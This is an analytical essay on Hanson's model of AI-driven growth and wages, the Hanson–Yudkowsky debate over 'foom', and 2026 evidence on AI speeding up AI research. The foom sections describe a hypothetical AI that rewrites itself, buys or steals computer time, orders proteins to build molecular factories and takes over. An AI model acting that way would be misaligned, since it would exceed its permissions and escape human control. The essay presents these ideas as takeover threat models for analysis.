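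Wages still fall under constant returns, but about half as fast. As machines get cheaper, investment becomes more profitable and the interest rate rises, which partly offsets the fall in machine prices. Under Hanson's diminishing returns, the interest rate does not change, and the gains go to the owners of scarce inputs that his equation does not list. He calls diminishing returns a cautious assumption, which is true for growth, but it is pessimistic for wages.

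### While people still have work that machines cannot do

Korinek and Suh describe the period before full automation as a race between automation and investment. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay, while new capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In one illustration, they fix capital at ten times the labor supply and make tasks hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise until machines can do about four fifths of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do ten elevenths.

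If machines eventually do everything, investment can delay the drop in wages but not prevent it. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages rise forever, much as they can in Hanson's line of jobs when the human advantage has no limit. A burst of automation could also make wages collapse and then recover once investment caught up. Trammell and Korinek caution that the size of the final collapse depends on how one interprets past data, because different assumptions about worker productivity fit the same data but imply different wages after full automation.

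In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues. The paper describes scenarios for the period to 2030 but gives no probabilities for them. In the extreme scenario, AI performs about half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows 15 percent a year.

| Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | Compared with no AI |
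|---|---|
| Output | 32% higher |
| Labor share of income | 45% instead of 60% |
| Total labor income | 0.5% higher |
| Total capital income | 81% higher |
| Average wage | 9.7% higher |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | 11.5% lower |
| Wages in all other occupations | 34% higher |
| Unemployment | 11.9% instead of 3.8% |

Workers as a group get a smaller share of a larger economy, and their total wages stay almost the same. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

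These scenarios resemble the middle of Hanson's line of jobs. AI does no physical work in them, so people who lose office jobs can become electricians or builders, and pay for that work rises because such labor is now relatively scarce. Hanson's rule that labor's share shrinks in proportion to the jobs it loses gives nearly the same figure. AI takes over 27 percent of labor's tasks outright, which would reduce a 60 percent share to 44 percent. Under full automation, displaced workers would have no such jobs to move into, and wages outside the office would no longer have this reason to rise.

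The average wage in the extreme scenario also depends on how quickly people can build new capital. If the supply of capital responds weakly, the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI. If the supply is unlimited at a fixed interest rate, the average wage is 30 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues trace this to a result by Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning, that new technology cannot lower the average wage when the interest rate is fixed. Wages in Hanson's model can fall at a fixed interest rate because he drops the assumption of constant returns.

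Wage data are still largely inconclusive. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as muted, with mixed evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations. Anthropic (2026) reports weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the most exposed US occupations, but this finding concerns jobs, not pay. Neither finding counts against Hanson's model, in which wages rise while machines do a minority of jobs.

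Labor's share of income is a more useful early sign, because in Hanson's model it starts falling with the first automated job. In the United States it has fallen by only about five percentage points since 1980, despite computerization. One reason is that people found new kinds of work, which the model leaves out. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and replaced about half of them from 1987 to 2017. New tasks can keep protecting wages only while people do them better than machines. Trammell and Korinek point out that a machine with every human ability could also do the new tasks.

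## Growth across the whole economy or within one AI system

Hanson's growth rates describe the world economy as a whole. Yudkowsky instead expects a fast rise in the power of one AI system, which he calls foom. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he sketches a scenario in which one system becomes able to raise its own intelligence by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing time on more computers. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. It uses hardware that already exists, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. By the time the easy improvements run out, the system is smart enough to design new proteins, order them from commercial laboratories by email, and use them to build molecular factories.

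In Hanson's picture, many people and firms own machine workers, competition keeps prices close to costs, and an innovation made in one place soon raises output everywhere. The 1998 model assumes all of this. It has one level of technology and one computer price for the entire economy, so no project can have better technology than its rivals. Its investment rule prevents a single owner from holding back the supply of machines. Because the model assumes economy-wide growth, its results are not evidence against foom. Hanson argued against foom separately, in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared and in later writing.

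### Many small innovations

Hanson expects growth across the whole economy rather than within one AI system, mainly because progress usually comes from many small improvements in many places. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, he points out that a complex product can have thousands of parts, so even a spectacular gain in one part usually does little for the whole. Most of the small improvements come from people who build and use things, and few from research laboratories. A system with many parts should therefore improve smoothly, and the world economy, which has the most parts, should improve most smoothly.

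He applied the same idea to minds in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Hanson sees intelligence as just the ability to do many mental tasks well, which both brains and computers achieve by combining specialized modules. A system that innovates well across many tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. He compares people who believe in foom to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines one blacksmith creating it alone.

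A small project could take over the world only if it became better at improving software than everyone else put together. Hanson asks how it could do that when everyone else is also trying. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, the project's rivals benefit too. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would give up the income from selling them.

Hanson makes an exception for emulations. An emulation that almost works isn't very useful, so the first one that does work could bring a sudden gain. This is a problem for the 1998 paper, which also covers emulations. In 2008, Hanson thought copying the brain was the best chance of reaching human-level machine intelligence within a century.

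Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later version of the case against foom from Hanson's book about a society of emulations. Hanson compares foom to the plot of a supervillain comic and lists 15 arguments against it. He argues that over 60 years the overall architecture of AI systems made only a modest difference to their performance, and that better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware. He also argues that most economic progress does not come from basic research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Hanson does not treat human evolution as a counterexample, because he thinks people left other primates far behind mainly by sharing culture, which did not require very different brains.

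The list is very compressed. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than he states them, and Muehlhauser agreed. Some of Hanson's views on AI also look wrong now. In 2014 he wrote that people were bad at making software that makes software, and that software might take centuries to rival human abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Hanson's point about rivals still holds despite this mistake, because faster progress everywhere gives no single project an advantage.

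### The growth eras

Hanson's other argument comes from history. He divides the human past into eras of roughly steady growth, each much faster than the one before:

| Era | Doubling time | Speedup over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

For the hunting era, Hanson measures growth by population, which rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over 2 million years. If another transition brought a speedup of the same size, output would double in between three weeks and three months. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he gives "a week to a month", which is shorter than his figures imply. Both ranges are far shorter than the 18-month doubling time in the 1998 paper's example, where growth speeds up only about tenfold.

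Hanson infers that the cause of another such jump would have to affect nearly the whole economy. Farming, mining, energy and transportation are each too small a part of a rich economy, while wages are about two thirds of all income. Machines that replace labor are therefore his leading candidate.

The past transitions happened across many communities, over millennia for farming and centuries for industry. This fits Hanson's view better than foom, but two cases are a small sample, and he admits that the evidence gets more speculative further back. The farming transition also left many people out, since it began with a few of the 4 million people then alive, and their descendants soon made up most of the world's population.

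The pattern is a weak guide to when the next transition will come. Hanson counts nine doublings of output in the hunting era, seven in the farming era, and ten in the industrial era by 2008. On that comparison, the next transition was already overdue. If he instead used the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, the transition would come by around 2075.

The 1998 paper cites a median forecast that output would begin doubling every one to two years around 2025, which means growth of 41 to 100 percent a year. The world economy still grows roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles output in about 23 years. The miss does not refute Hanson's reading of history, because a median forecast allows even odds of a later date, but it does show that the dates deserve little confidence.

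### Smarter minds and faster researchers

Yudkowsky accepts that an economy of emulations might double in months, but he objects that Hanson's machines can only do what people already do, so the 1998 paper cannot address what happens when a mind smarter than any human designs its successor. Employers today can't hire a researcher with a brain three times the usual size, so they hire more researchers. With AI, they could use the computing power needed to run more minds to run larger, faster or better-designed ones instead. Yudkowsky expects adding minds to help least and improving their design to help most, and observes that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output.

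Hanson read a draft and replied that omitting these factors from a formal model did not mean he thought they were negligible, because every model has to leave out something important. Yudkowsky granted this but argued that the omission makes Hanson's growth estimates predictably too low. Hanson also regards his estimates as cautious, so they agree on the direction of the error. However, smarter machines would also speed up growth across the whole economy if many firms could buy them.

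Yudkowsky next objects that computer prices in the 1998 model fall at a fixed rate no matter who designs the computers. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months. If the researchers ran on computers, they would work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next would take nine months and the one after that four and a half. These intervals add up to 36 months, when speed would become infinite. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that number, but he thinks any reasonable account of how people improve computers implies faster progress once computers do the research.

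Hanson partly agrees with this objection. His learning-by-doing version lets computer prices respond to the economy, and in 2008 he expected computers to improve faster as more people used and studied them. The objection is a good criticism of assuming fixed technology growth, but it doesn't show that the gains would go to one system.

They disagree more deeply about method. Hanson prefers the outside view, a term from psychology for estimating from how similar cases turned out instead of imagining the details of a new one. For example, people better predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year. In the 2008 debate, he argued that people should test new abstractions on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future.

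Yudkowsky answers with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a statistical pattern can break down when the behavior behind it changes. For example, economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed stopped trying, people came to expect inflation and the trade-off shifted. Yudkowsky considers Hanson's eras similarly fragile evidence about AI, because human brains stayed essentially the same while people developed all their technology. He adds that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different comparison. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates the growth of computing power, and one online commenter compared the singularity to past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true.

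This weakens the historical argument considerably, because the answer depends on which comparison one chooses. But Yudkowsky has no equally concrete alternative. He concedes that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions, and has called for others to work out the returns to investing in intelligence more formally.

Yudkowsky later thought that world output might barely accelerate before an AI system takes over. Foom makes this possible, because a system that improves itself on existing computers does not need to build factories or sell anything first. If so, slow economic growth would not be reassuring. It would also be weak evidence for foom, because growth would be just as slow if AI were not very capable yet.

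### Whether research feedback favors one developer

Trammell and Korinek's review also covers models in which AI automates research. A simple equation for such a feedback loop is

S' = cS^q

where S is the quality of AI software, S' is its rate of improvement and c is a constant. The exponent q combines two effects. Better AI does more research, which raises q, and further improvements get harder to find, which lowers it. When q is below one, the growth rate falls over time. When q equals one, growth is steady. Above one, growth accelerates, and if the equation held forever, S would become infinite on a particular date.

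The equation does not specify whose software S is. If developers share or quickly copy each other's work, S can stand for the whole industry's software, and the loop speeds up everyone's progress. If each developer learns only from its own work, a small lead can become enormous. Suppose q is 1.5 and two developers follow the same path three months apart. A year before the leader's software would become infinitely good, it is 1.6 times as good as the follower's. One month before, it is 16 times as good. If q were 1, the ratio would stay constant.

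A feedback loop in research therefore does not by itself imply that one developer pulls ahead, because the outcome also depends on how long rivals take to catch up compared with how fast the leader improves. If AI doubled in quality every 18 months, a rival three months behind would have an AI 89 percent as good as the leader's. If it doubled every week, the leader's AI would be about 8,000 times as good as the rival's. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a case that even he finds implausible, in which someone discovers a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds later. No rival is likely to find the trick within those five seconds.

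He also gives two examples of how sharing matters. China's economy grew faster than Australia's because China could easily import knowledge others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import the genetic changes that made humans smarter, so they fell further behind. Yudkowsky leans toward a local outcome for AI, mainly because he expects very high returns to improving intelligence. But chess programs improved faster after programmers began sharing code, which made him take Hanson's alternative more seriously.

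Even if AI systems shared advances with each other, people might not benefit. Yudkowsky notes that new ways of thinking would be much harder to transfer to human brains than to other AI systems. People could therefore fall behind even if no single AI dominated the economy, just as wages can collapse in Hanson's model without anyone taking over.

### The leading developers in 2026

The leading developers are close together on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot, with Google's best model close behind at 166. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2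 Astra soon joined it at the top. Neither model can yet fully replace a worker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for its employees.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka (2026) compared the two in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The lag varies by skill, and Barry finds a longer one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

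The lag shows no clear sign of growing. It was 71 days when Llama 3.1 405B came out, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This favors Hanson, although Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap in progress can also grow while the lag stays constant. If the leaders now improve twice as fast as before, they make as much progress in 64 days as they used to make in 128.

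The leaders may be improving that fast. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

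Research work has probably sped up more than progress in the models has. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, an essay that calls for slowing AI development, cites METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that the work is about ten times faster. Work that is ten times faster can make progress only twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power and the easiest ideas run out first. The same constraints lower q and limit growth in models with weak links.

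OpenAI's figures also suggest a strong but incomplete loop. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. People still set the priorities and had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, in OpenAI's November results, agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

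Observers disagree about where this leads. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Extrapolating from benchmarks overestimates the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete with an 80 percent success rate by a factor of 33. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) also expects no fast takeoff, though he wrote in March, before these measurements. METR, by contrast, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

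Some of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local takeoff already hold. There are few leading projects, and Lambert sees two or perhaps three laboratories forming an oligopoly. The leading projects also keep much of their research secret. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

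An oligopoly falls between the small team that Hanson found implausible and the competitive market in his model. A few firms might charge well above cost for machine labor, in which case buyers would employ fewer machines and output would be lower. If the firms charged twice the cost, the ceiling on human wages would double, delaying the fall in wages by two years. Good open-weight models would limit how much the firms could charge.
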